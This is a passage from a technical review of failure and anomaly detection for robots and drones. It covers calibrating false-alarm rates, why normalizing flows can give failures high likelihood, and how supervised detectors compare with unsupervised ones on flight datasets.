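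By the same argument, the lowest false-alarm rate this method can guarantee with n runs is 1/(n + 1). Guaranteeing 10 percent therefore requires at least 9 runs, 5 percent requires 19, and 1 percent requires 99. An engineer who used all ten of ALFA's fault-free drone flights this way could guarantee no better than 9 percent per flight and would have no normal flights left for training.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Random scores would also satisfy it while missing nearly every failure, so the detector must still be tested on real or staged failures to measure how many it catches.

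Huang and colleagues ran such a test with 20 kinds of failure on four surgical tasks, two simulated and two real. Their flow predicts what the camera should see after a few movements and, like logpZO, scores the length of the noise vector. With the camera on the robot's wrist, their main model detected 95.6 percent of failures and raised false alarms on 2.5 percent of successful runs. The averages over four training seeds were 93.4 and 4.7 percent, so the main model was better than a typical one. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The researchers induced 230 of the 320 failures, and the other 90 occurred naturally.

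A single threshold can be too crude when scores normally rise and fall during a task, for instance when the gripper touches an object. Xu and colleagues therefore use a threshold that changes over time. They average the scores of one group of successful runs at each moment, then measure how far each run in a second group rises above that average at its worst point. These largest rises determine how far above the average to place the threshold. (The formula in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, which would measure drops instead of rises and is probably a misprint.)

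Only the second group counts towards n. In five of the eight calibrations for real robots, it contained 12 to 18 runs. Those calibrations could guarantee false-alarm rates of 5.3 to 7.7 percent at best, above the 5 percent that Xu and colleagues aimed for.

### What breaks the guarantee

The calculation assumes that a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. The assumption fails when conditions change. Xu and colleagues calibrated the detectors for towel folding with a flat towel, then tested them with a crumpled one beside an unfamiliar blue spatula. In another test, they replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. In these conditions, most detectors flagged too many successful runs, and some flagged nearly all of them.

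Recalibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but engineers would have to collect those runs before they could rely on the alarm. Xu and colleagues suggest that some of the successful runs the alarm flagged were slow or jerky enough to count as failures. They may be right, but reclassifying those runs changes the definition of failure after the test.

Smaller changes, such as in temperature, could matter too. Brockmann and colleagues warmed up their robot for half an hour before each recording session to exclude temperature effects. A detector calibrated on a warm robot might raise false alarms when the robot starts cold.

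A policy may also succeed even if it hesitates or takes a different route from the experts who demonstrated the task. RC-NF monitors a policy but takes its threshold from expert demonstrations, so the guarantee doesn't cover this difference. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by calibrating on successful runs of the policy itself.

Treating dependent time steps as separate cases also breaks the guarantee. Suppose each of 19 runs has 200 steps. Poor lighting in one run may raise all 200 of its scores together, so the 3,800 scores don't guarantee the false-alarm rate below 0.03 percent that independent scores would allow. Using only the peak score from each run avoids this error. Zhou and colleagues don't make clear whether they calibrate RC-NF with one value per run or one per time step.

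The difference matters because a detector checks its score repeatedly during a run. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a run with 200 checks will almost certainly produce at least one. A threshold based on peak scores covers all the checks within a run, provided that new runs are about as long as the calibration runs. False alarms can still accumulate across runs.

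Using several detectors also raises the false-alarm rate. If two detectors each have a 5 percent false-alarm rate and either can stop the robot, the combined rate can be as high as 10 percent. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Event Sequences* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores using the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed rate between them. To keep the combined rate within 5 percent, each score would have a limit of 2.5 percent, and guaranteeing that takes at least 39 calibration runs.

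Even when every assumption holds, the 5 percent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs that an engineer might have collected. With 19 runs, there is a 14 percent chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 10 percent, and the engineer would then use that threshold every day. Zhang and colleagues address this problem by also proving a guarantee that applies to the particular calibration set in use.

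### Unusual but harmless behaviour

A person walking in the background can raise the anomaly score without affecting the robot's work. More calibration runs won't prevent this unless they include the same kind of event. Two recent detectors therefore look for additional evidence of failure before raising an alarm.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, check both whether the robot's observations are novel and whether its policy is uncertain about what to do. Their detector, FIPER, measures novelty with random network distillation instead of a flow. It measures uncertainty by sampling many possible plans from the policy and calculating how widely they are spread. It raises an alarm only if both measures stay high over a short period. Requiring both can't cause more false alarms than either measure alone, so FIPER needs no Bonferroni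 correction.

FIPER distinguished failures from harmless novelty better than earlier methods in five simulated and real environments. But it may not raise an alarm if the robot repeatedly chooses the same bad movement in an unfamiliar scene, because the spread of the robot's plans will be small.

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text, to assess whether each suspected anomaly threatens the task. The paper's detector, FIDeL, first compares the camera image with stored features of successful demonstrations. If the image is unusual enough, FIDeL sends it to the vision-language model with a matching image from a demonstration, a description of the task and a map of the suspicious areas.

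Rolland and colleagues tested FIDeL on BotFails, a new dataset of ten household and industrial tasks, and on a soldering robot. Both tests include harmless anomalies as well as failures. Before adding the vision-language model, they compared how well different scores detect anomalies of either kind.

| Score | AUROC on BotFails | AUROC on soldering |
|---|---|---|
| FIDeL's comparison with stored features | 0.71 | 0.87 |
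| logpZO | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| lopO | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Neither flow-based score was the best on either dataset. The ordinary log-likelihood did worse than logpZO on both, and on soldering it even did worse than the autoencoder. In theory, a flow can compute an exact density, but this was no advantage here, perhaps because the calculation is so difficult for large observations.

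When Rolland and colleagues counted harmless anomalies as normal on the soldering task, the share of normal observations that their unfiltered detector did not flag fell by 23 percentage points. Filtering with the vision-language model recovered much of this loss. FIDeL then flagged 85.8 percent of failure observations and left 74.8 percent of the others unflagged. The remaining quarter would be far too many false alarms if each one stopped the robot.

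The filter also misclassified a few real failures as harmless. It can't make up for these by catching failures that the anomaly score missed, because it checks only the images that the score flagged. For example, if the robot presses the right buttons in the wrong order, each image may look normal, in which case the vision-language model never receives any of them.

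## Can a failure look more probable than normal operation?

A detector trained only on normal data relies on failures having a low density. But flows sometimes give abnormal data a higher density than their training data. Researchers discovered this with images and still disagree about the cause, which determines whether flows for drones and robots are likely to have the same weakness.

### House numbers that look more normal than photographs

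In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a large flow with coupling layers, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. They then used it to score SVHN's pictures of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where lower means more probable, new CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and SVHN pictures averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 values, so the average log-density of the SVHN pictures was about 2,290 higher.

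An alarm triggered by low density would do far worse than guessing here. Morningstar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.064 for Glow on the same two collections, as cited in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026).

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion when they trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It also occurred in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. Averaging five flows didn't remove it, and stopping the training early wouldn't either. However, a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave photographs a lower density.

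Images with the same value in every pixel had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension. This is worrying for sensor monitoring, because a stuck sensor also produces a constant signal.

### Smooth images are easy to predict

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the problem to what coupling layers learn. A coupling layer uses some of the pixels to predict the others, and better predictions allow a higher likelihood. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so the layer can predict a pixel well from its neighbours in any smooth image, whatever the image shows. A flow trained on clothing could fill in the missing pixels of digits, which it had never seen. Images of house numbers often have large patches of a single colour, which makes them even easier to predict than photographs.

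When Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks inside the layers so that they couldn't copy their input, the flow trained on clothing images gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The same change helped a flow trained on celebrity faces, but that flow still gave house numbers a slightly higher likelihood than faces.

Coupling layers can't be the whole explanation, because PixelCNN and variational autoencoders have the same problem without them. The type of network inside the layers may also matter. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports a milder problem in flows with dense networks, which have no built-in preference for neighbouring pixels. But when Kim and colleagues reduced each image to 1,024 components and used dense networks in a Real NVP flow, the AUROC for photographs against house numbers was still only 0.23.

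Training on normal data can't by itself determine whether a failure gets a higher density than normal operation. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density, another density has the same values on the training data but arbitrarily high values at any finite set of other points. Both fit the training data equally well, so the design of the flow determines which unfamiliar images get a high density.

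### The most probable signal may not be typical

Even a correct density can be higher for a failure than for normal operation. Suppose a vibration sensor takes 100 readings, which in normal flight are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density of the 100 readings together is −91.9 minus half the sum of their squares. In normal flight that sum is about 100, so the log-density averages −141.9, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the sensor sticks at 0, the log-density is −91.9, which is the highest value possible and seven standard deviations above the average for normal flight.

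Yet normal flight would practically never produce 100 zeros in a row. Windows close to all zeros have a high density, but there are so few of them that their total probability is tiny. Nearly all the probability belongs to windows whose squared readings add up to about 100. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) call this region the typical set. They suggest that house numbers, like the row of zeros, have a high density but lie outside it.

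Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain the inversion by splitting the average log-likelihood into two parts:

average log-likelihood = −KL(data ‖ model) − entropy of the data.

The KL divergence lowers the score of data that differ from the model. Higher entropy, which means the data are more spread out, also lowers the score, so steady or simple data score higher. Suppose the faulty vibration sensor's readings still vary, but with a standard deviation of only 0.1. For each reading, the KL divergence is 1.81 and the entropy is −0.88, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.92. Normal readings have a KL divergence of 0 and an entropy of 1.42, so their average is −1.42. The faulty signal looks more probable even though the model of normal flight is perfect.

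### Is the model simply wrong?

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) rejects the typical-set explanation and attributes high likelihoods for abnormal data to errors in the learned density. The argument assumes that normal and abnormal data don't overlap. If the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs contains no house numbers, its density at a house number is zero, and a flow that assigns a high density there must be wrong.

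Such errors can easily cause an inversion. For example, the drone that normally flies at 15 or 25 metres per second hardly ever flies at 20. A single bell curve fitted to its speeds has a mean of 20, so it gives the highest density to the rarest of these speeds. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a similar example and argues that models of complex images probably contain such errors.

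Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question the assumption that the two kinds of data don't overlap. Adding even a little Gaussian noise to the photographs would give every image, including every house number, at least a small probability density. The assumption also doesn't fit the stuck vibration sensor, since a run of near-zero readings is possible in normal flight.

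*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that better density models often aren't better detectors, which suggests that errors in the density aren't the main cause. Among Real NVP flows of different sizes trained on faces, those that modelled faces better weren't reliably better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs. With a simpler density model of image features, deliberately making the model worse steadily improved detection.

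These explanations can all be partly right. An image of a house number may be easy to predict, have low entropy and lie where the flow fits badly. *Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental reasons as unresolved. For a stuck sensor, though, low entropy is enough to cause an inversion.

### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh raise a more basic objection. A nonlinear change of scale, such as taking a logarithm, can alter how readings rank by likelihood, although converting metres to kilometres does not.

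The extreme case uses the cumulative distribution function F(x), which is the probability of a reading no higher than x. Its slope is the density p(x). If we replace each reading x with u = F(x), the change-of-variables formula gives

density of u = p(x) / |du/dx| = p(x) / p(x) = 1.

In the first example, the densities at airspeeds of 20 and 24 metres per second were 0.40 and 0.00013. In the new coordinate u, these readings become 0.5 and 0.99997, and both have a density of 1. The transformation loses no information, because we can convert u back to x, but we can no longer rank the readings by density. We can do the same with several channels by transforming each one using its distribution given the channels before it.

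Ordinary choices of scale can also matter. Suppose the natural logarithm of a motor's vibration strength follows a standard normal distribution.

| Vibration strength | Density of the strength | Density of its logarithm | Density after applying F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (nearly still) | 0.28 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 1 (usual) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5 (violent) | 0.02 | 0.11 | 1 |

Even with a perfect density model, the scale used to record vibration can change which readings look suspicious. Violent shaking would look more suspicious than near-stillness if an engineer recorded the vibration's strength directly, but less suspicious if the engineer recorded it in decibels, a logarithmic scale.

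Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of readings by density. For a positive score s(x), stretching the scale so that dz/dx = p(x)/s(x) gives the new coordinate z a density of s(x). They also show that, with two or more channels, we can swap the densities of a normal reading and an anomaly without changing the overall distribution. A flow that turns normal data into a perfect standard normal distribution therefore doesn't guarantee that anomalies end up far from the centre.

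This proves that density alone can't guarantee detection, but not that density usually fails to detect failures. Engineers don't choose their units to hide failures, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that such tampering is rare. Measurements are needed to establish how often failures look more probable than normal operation in practice.

### Inversion was rare in 47 datasets

Kim and colleagues measured this on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for testing anomaly detectors. Each row of a table is one case, such as a patient or a transaction, and most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns. They used NICE, a simple flow whose layers shift values without input-dependent scaling. They trained it on half of the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies, treating low likelihood as the sign of an anomaly.

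This simple test had a mean AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the next-best method. Its average rank of 3.7 was the best of the 14 methods. The researchers chose each method's settings to give the highest average AUROC on these same datasets, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

An AUROC below 0.5 may just mean that a dataset is difficult, so Kim and colleagues define inversion by comparing the flow with other detectors. Inversion occurs if the fraction of other detectors with a higher AUROC than the flow is greater than β, and each of those detectors leads the flow by more than γ. They tried β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no dataset met both conditions.

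The second condition is very strict, because one detector barely ahead of the flow can prevent a dataset from counting. But the result doesn't depend on this strictness, because the largest lead any detector had over the flow on any dataset was 0.17, far below the smallest γ in that range.

The flow's AUROC was below 0.5, the literal definition of an inversion, on one dataset, which was about yeast. It scored 0.47 there, but eight of the 13 other methods also scored below 0.5, and the best reached 0.63. The flow's AUROC was below 0.6 on four more datasets.

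### Why tables differ from images

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference from images. The first is that tables have fewer dimensions. Suppose an anomaly has the same mean as normal data in every channel, but a standard deviation 10 percent smaller. If the channels are independent and follow bell curves, a perfect density model has an AUROC of 0.47 with one channel, 0.15 with 100 and less than 0.001 with 1,000. The AUROC falls because each channel makes the anomaly look slightly more normal, and these small effects add up.

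Their experiment with images partly supports this. When they reduced the images from 1,024 components to 30, the AUROC for faces against house numbers rose from 0.12 to 0.47. It was still below 0.5, so having many dimensions makes inversion worse but isn't necessary for it.

The second reason is that columns in a table are usually less strongly related than pixels. The researchers measured this by estimating the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary. For CIFAR-10 it was 11, or 0.4 percent of the 3,072 numbers in an image. For two of the tabular datasets, satellite and waveform, it was 42 and 81 percent of the number of columns. Of the 28 datasets on which the flow wasn't among the two best methods, 82 percent had an intrinsic dimension below half the number of columns. This figure is harder to interpret without the corresponding share for the other 19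 datasets.

Kim and colleagues don't claim that their result applies to tables that are more like images. One example they mention is genetic data, which can have tens of thousands of closely related columns.

### Is telemetry more like a table or an image?

A single reading from ALFA has 31 channels, about as many as a typical table has columns. But a 60-second window from the SWaT water-treatment testbed contains 3,060 numbers, almost as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and successive readings resemble each other much as neighbouring pixels do. Kim and colleagues show with artificial data that the intrinsic dimension shrinks as neighbouring values become more strongly correlated. Windows of telemetry may therefore be closer to images than to tables.

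The evidence from time series is mixed. Most versions of tcNF showed a clear inversion on counts of people entering a building, but MVT-Flow did well on complete runs of an industrial robot, so long windows don't always cause inversion. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), a study of electrical recordings from the brain, found that generative methods, the family that includes flows, detected unfamiliar data substantially better than classifier-based methods. This is encouraging for other time series, but doing better than classifiers doesn't rule out inversion for particular failures.

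Scoring one reading at a time, given the past readings, keeps the number of dimensions low but can make a stuck sensor even harder to detect. Suppose an airspeed signal, rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.95 between successive readings. The best prediction is 0.95 times the last reading, with a typical error of 0.31. If the sensor freezes at 3, a value that would be suspicious by itself, the model predicts 2.85, so the error is only 0.15, about half the typical error. For as long as the sensor stays frozen, its anomaly score is −0.13, compared with an average of 0.25 in normal flight, so it looks more normal than a working sensor.

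Other channels can help if the flow includes them. If engine power rises but the measured airspeed doesn't change, the flow may assign that combination a low probability. In steady cruise there may be no such mismatch.

### Likelihood ratios

One remedy is to divide the density under normal operation by a second density. A change of coordinates, such as rescaling, multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. If the second density describes the failure exactly, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, thresholding this ratio gives the highest detection rate for a given false-alarm rate. For unknown failures, researchers need a more general background distribution as the second density.

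Kirichenko and colleagues describe two such methods for images. Ren and colleagues use a separate model of background statistics, while Serrà and colleagues correct the likelihood for the image's complexity, measured by how well it compresses. A constant signal compresses to almost nothing, so this correction would remove much of its likelihood advantage. Le Lan and Dinh point out that choosing a background still means guessing what anomalies look like.

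Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without making assumptions about the anomalies it should detect.

### Typicality tests

A typicality test raises an alarm when the likelihood is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues average −log p over a batch of observations and measure how far this is from the average on the training data. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from normal data held out from training. The stuck vibration sensor would trigger the alarm because its likelihood score was seven standard deviations above the normal average.

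With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test detected 42 percent of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and it raised false alarms on about 1 percent of normal batches. The test can't detect abnormal data that have the same average likelihood as normal data. A flow trained on faces gave faces and CIFAR-10 photographs such similar likelihoods that the test couldn't separate them even in large batches.

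Kirichenko and colleagues object that, in most applications, observations don't arrive in batches that are either all normal or all abnormal. This matters less for telemetry, because a stuck elevator or a frozen sensor affects many readings in a row. But an engineer would have to set the threshold using whole stretches of normal flight, because successive readings aren't independent.

In the study of 47 datasets, however, a typicality test did worse overall than the simple likelihood test. A typicality test also raises alarms for unusually high likelihood, and some of these are false. To keep the same false-alarm rate, it has to raise fewer alarms for low likelihood, so it can miss more failures if most of them have low likelihood.

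### Scoring learned features

A flow can also score features extracted from the data, as RC-NF does with the positions of objects in a video. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on 1,792 features from a network that classifies photographs. The flows trained on features of faces or house numbers distinguished those images from the other collections with AUROCs close to 1. The flow trained on CIFAR-10 features reached only 0.73 against house numbers, though this is still much higher than 0.064.

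In *Learning Discriminative and Generalizable Anomaly Detector for Dynamic Graph with Limited Supervision*, Tian, Qi and colleagues (2026) detect unusual interactions in networks, such as those between users and pages on Wikipedia. Their detector uses features that show how much each new event changes a summary of the past. It can also use a few labelled anomalies to push the likelihoods of normal and abnormal events apart. On the Wikipedia data, removing the change features lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.78, while replacing the two separated boundaries with a single one left the AUROC unchanged.

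The standard deviation of the last 100 readings would suit a stuck sensor better than features that measure change, because a stuck sensor's readings don't change. This standard deviation is usually between 0.86 and 1.14 for the working vibration sensor and 0 for a stuck one. A flow trained on this feature should give the stuck sensor a very low density, but a simple alarm for any standard deviation below 0.5 would catch it too.

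## Do supervised detectors do better?

A supervised detector learns from labelled failures, so it can detect failures that don't look improbable. On recordings of real drones, supervised detectors have done much better than detectors that don't use labels. However, the test flights in these experiments mostly contained the same kinds of failure as the training flights.

### Decision trees on summary statistics

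Wei and colleagues' AeroTSBoost is a detector that doesn't use a neural network. It cuts each flight into 9.6-second windows and summarises every channel in a window with 18 numbers, including the mean, the standard deviation, the change from the first reading to the last and the correlation between successive readings. The main dataset has 87 usable channels, so each window becomes a list of 1,566 numbers.

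A program called LightGBM then builds as many as 1,600 decision trees from the labelled windows. Each tree sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the spread of a motor's output exceeds some value. Each new tree corrects errors made by earlier ones, and the trees together produce the anomaly score.

The main dataset is UAV-SEAD, which Kabaoglu and Sariel recorded with six quadcopter designs, mostly indoors. They staged none of the anomalies. Experts labelled the flights by looking for differences between the drone's real movement and its software's estimate. In one flight, the estimated position drifted sideways and then jumped back, although the drone had hardly tilted.

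Wei and colleagues used 1,389 of these flights and divided them in three ways. The table gives AUROC followed by AUCPR. The last column shows the best value of each measure among the detectors that don't use labels, so its two numbers can come from different detectors.

| Split | Test windows | AeroTSBoost | Best without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | the last part of each flight | 0.952 / 0.752 | 0.748 / 0.248 |
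| Purged chronological | the same, without windows near a boundary | 0.944 / 0.607 | 0.740 / 0.158 |
| Leave-log-out | flights absent from training | 0.933 / 0.639 | 0.747 / 0.220 |

The chronological split is the easiest. An average flight lasts 136 seconds, so its test part is only about the last 21 seconds, and an anomaly can start in the training part and continue into the test part. The purged split discards windows within at least 10.8 seconds of a boundary, which removed about two-thirds of the anomalous test windows. AeroTSBoost's AUROC falls slightly with each stricter split. The AUCPRs are harder to compare because the share of anomalies differs between splits.

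The leave-log-out split best represents a new flight. On that split, the six detectors that used no labels had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.75 and AUCPRs of 0.18 to 0.22, far below AeroTSBoost's 0.933 and 0.639.

Labels alone don't explain this gap, because a linear classifier trained on the same labels and the same 1,566 numbers reached only 0.81 and 0.24. Unlike a weighted sum, trees can combine conditions, such as high thrust with falling height. The exact choice of summary numbers mattered much less. With only basic statistics, the trees reached 0.929 and 0.629, within the variation between seeds.

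### Was the comparison fair to detectors without labels?

Almost 6 percent of the training windows were anomalous, and Wei and colleagues don't say whether they removed them before fitting the detectors that don't use labels. Leaving them in could make those detectors much worse. *ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets and also tested the effect of repeated anomalies. With six copies of each anomaly, the median AUROC of detectors without labels fell by 16 percent, while that of supervised detectors hardly changed. A drone anomaly that lasts many seconds causes similar repetition, because neighbouring windows overlap.

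The labels may also count some real anomalies as normal. The 141 suspicious flights that Kabaoglu and Sariel left uncategorised have no periods labelled as anomalous. At least 134 of them must be among the 1,389, and their windows presumably count as normal. A detector trained only on normal data would then score lower for flagging those windows, while a classifier could learn from the labels to ignore them.

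None of the baselines was a flow. In Kim and colleagues' study of 47 tabular datasets, a simple flow had the best average AUROC of 14 methods, so a flow might have done better than the detectors Wei and colleagues chose. But many of the 1,566 numbers are closely related, such as the mean and median of the same channel, and flows may be more likely to give anomalies a high density on such data.

### Large differences between failure families

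UAV-SEAD divides anomalies into four families. External position anomalies affect position data from sources such as cameras and laser scanners, while global position anomalies affect GPS.

| Family | Flights in UAV-SEAD | AUCPR, chronological | AUCPR, leave-log-out | Average anomalies in leave-log-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External position | 197 | 0.775 | 0.660 ± 0.075 | 29 |
| Global position | 41 | 0.338 | 0.258 ± 0.212 | 10 |
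| Altitude | 78 | 0.184 | 0.101 ± 0.015 | 15 |
| Mechanical and electrical | 47 | 0.211 | 0.409 ± 0.084 | 6 |

AeroTSBoost's overall score depends heavily on external position anomalies, which make up nearly half of the anomalous test windows and are the easiest to detect. Their larger number accounts for part of this advantage, because AUCPR rises with the share of anomalies in a test. But if Wei and colleagues compared each anomaly family with all the normal windows, chance-level AUCPR in the chronological test was about 5 percent for external position and 2 percent for the others. That difference is far too small to explain the results.

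External position anomalies also provide the most training examples, but this can't be the whole explanation either, because altitude anomalies occur in nearly twice as many flights as GPS anomalies and are still harder to detect. In an example from Kabaoglu and Sariel, the thrust and a distance sensor both show that the drone's height is changing, but the estimated height stays the same because the software rejects the change as an error. The anomaly only becomes clear from comparing the channels. AeroTSBoost summarises each channel separately, so its trees have to learn such combinations from examples.

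The AUCPR of 0.41 for mechanical and electrical anomalies on new flights is well above chance, but each test contained only about six such anomalies, so the figure could change considerably with other flights.

### Why the ALFA results don't show that CalNF is worse

Wei and colleagues also tested AeroTSBoost on ALFA, using whole flights held out of training. It reached an AUROC of 0.977 and an AUCPR of 0.926, compared with 0.650 and 0.263 for Isolation Forest. About 18 percent of the windows were anomalous, so Isolation Forest's AUCPR was only slightly better than the 0.18 or so expected by chance.

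*TGTV* reports a similar AUCPR of 0.976 for a much more complicated neural detector. In the same test, LightGBM alone reached 0.972. Decision trees therefore seem to be enough to detect ALFA's failures when there are plenty of labels.

CalNF's AUROC on ALFA was only 0.70, but its task was very different.

| | CalNF | AeroTSBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in training | one flight, 58 readings | many of ALFA's 36 faulty flights |
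| Signals | actual and commanded orientation | 443 channels |
| Data behind each score | about a quarter of a second | 9.6 seconds |
| Share of failures | about 36 percent of test readings | about 18 percent of all windows |

The lower share of failures can't explain AeroTSBoost's better results, because it makes a high AUCPR harder to reach. The other three differences all favour AeroTSBoost.

Using 443 channels could also give a classifier shortcuts. ALFA's engine failures last until the end of the flight, so any channel that rises steadily during a flight, such as a counter, could help separate failures from normal flying. Wei and colleagues don't list the channels. *TGTV* started from 31 channels and did about as well, so the high scores probably don't depend on such a shortcut.

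Isolation Forest did poorly on ALFA, but Gong and colleagues' diffusion detector, also trained only on normal data, had F1 scores above 0.98. However, they adjusted these scores with affiliation metrics, which give more credit to alarms closer in time to the fault and treat each fault as one event. AeroTSBoost's best F1 of 0.87 comes from counting individual windows, so the two results aren't comparable.

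### What happens when the failure type is new?

Even when whole flights are kept out of training, their failures can still be of types the detector was trained on. ALFA has 23 engine failures, so an ordinary split puts some in training and some in the test set. AeroTSBoost's high scores therefore show mainly that it can recognise new instances of known failure types.

The averages can also hide rare types. A detector could miss both of ALFA's elevator failures completely and still have an AUCPR above 0.9.

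Three of ALFA's fault types occur in only one flight each, so when one of these flights is in the test set, its labeled fault type is absent from the training data. Results for these flights would be informative, but neither Wei and colleagues nor *TGTV* reports them separately. Even these fault types closely resemble others in the data. For instance, the flight with two stuck ailerons resembles the seven flights with one stuck aileron.

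A classifier can easily miss a type of failure unrelated to any in its training data. If its trees have learned to detect failures by low engine speed, they will give a stuck elevator a low anomaly score because the engine still runs normally. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues for supervised detectors but acknowledges that they can't extrapolate effectively to failures unlike any on record. It recommends detectors that need no labels for newly commissioned machines and supervised ones once enough failures have accumulated.

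Tests that leave out an entire failure type are hard to find for drones, but one exists in particle physics. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) describes a search for defects in recordings from ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN. A learned detector trained on known defects found 17.4 percent of the defects of a type left out of its training data, with a false-positive rate of about 1 percent. A simpler scanning method found 24.5 percent.

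Another version of the detector, trained only on generic artificial disturbances, found 35.7 percent of all defects. The disturbances imitated broad mechanisms, such as a fault in one small area, a fault across a region or an error in the energy scale. The real test cases followed the same mechanisms, so only their patterns were new to the detector. For a drone, the equivalent would be training on many kinds of mismatch between commands and movement, then testing on a particular stuck control surface.

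### How many labelled failures are enough?

Han and colleagues measured how performance changes as a detector receives more labelled anomalies. They tested ordinary classifiers and methods they call semi-supervised, which learn from a few labels and unlabelled data.

| Share of training anomalies with labels | Median AUROC, semi-supervised | Median AUROC, ordinary classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.756 | 0.608 |
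| 5 percent | 0.810 | 0.727 |

With 1 percent of the anomalies labelled, most semi-supervised methods did better than the best detector trained without labels. Most ordinary classifiers needed 10 percent to do so. These percentages are hard to apply to drones, because 1 percent could mean 50 anomalies in one dataset and three in another.

In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2026) varied the number of faults directly. In their simulation, normal data form three clusters and faults lie around the surface of a sphere. They removed all faults from the training data of detectors that don't use labels.

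The table shows the range containing 95 percent of the AUROCs on their harder, ten-channel problem. A perfect model of both classes would reach about 0.99. The nearest-neighbour method scores a reading by its distance from normal examples, while XGBOD feeds the scores of several such detectors into a classifier.

| Detector | 5 faults | 10 faults | 25 faults | 50 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, normal data only | 0.954–0.975 | 0.965–0.975 | 0.968–0.974 | 0.969–0.974 |
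| XGBOD | 0.870–0.963 | 0.885–0.971 | 0.947–0.977 | 0.967–0.981 |
| Deep SAD | 0.845–0.917 | 0.919–0.947 | 0.940–0.960 | 0.952–0.967 |
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier | 0.355–0.922 | 0.514–0.951 | 0.917–0.967 | 0.948–0.975 |

With 20 or fewer faults, detectors trained only on normal data performed best. Detectors that use labels usually overtook them between 25 and 50 faults. The number of normal examples made little difference. With five faults, the standard classifier was sometimes worse than guessing. Even with 50, XGBOD was only slightly better than the nearest-neighbour method.

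Having few faults also makes it hard to choose a detector. Wheat and colleagues selected the one with the best AUROC in validation and tested it on new data. With five faults, its AUROC could drop by 0.13 on the ten-channel problem and by 0.48 on an easier two-channel problem.

These thresholds come from two artificial problems, so they are only a rough guide. The simulated faults are independent, so an engineer applying the thresholds should count failed flights rather than windows. By that count, ALFA's 36 faulty flights are within the range where labels start to help, but its two elevator failures are far below it.

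Complex models can also struggle when there are few flights to train on. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) uses 18 real drone flights, 12 of them with chipped propeller blades, and tests on each flight after training on the other 17. Deep networks overfitted and did worse than a likelihood-ratio method borrowed from particle physics. The AUROC was 0.92 when the damage affected 10 percent of a blade and 0.80 when it affected 5 percent, although the confidence intervals were wide.

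Labels help more when failures resemble one another. Han and colleagues created artificial anomalies and found that a few labels were very useful for detecting clustered ones. For anomalies scattered around the normal data, most methods with labels did worse than the best method without them, although the researchers chose that best method after seeing the results, which an engineer couldn't do. Repeated failures of the same part would probably form a cluster, unlike a collection of unrelated failures.

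### Methods that use a few failures but look for others

Some methods learn from known failures but still treat anything far from normal as suspicious. In Deep SAD, the method introduced in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, a neural network turns each reading into a point. Training pulls normal readings towards a fixed centre and pushes known failures away from it. If d is the distance from the centre, the training loss given in *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021), a study of radar data, is essentially

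[Σ d² over n normal readings + η Σ 1/d² over m known failures] / (n + m),

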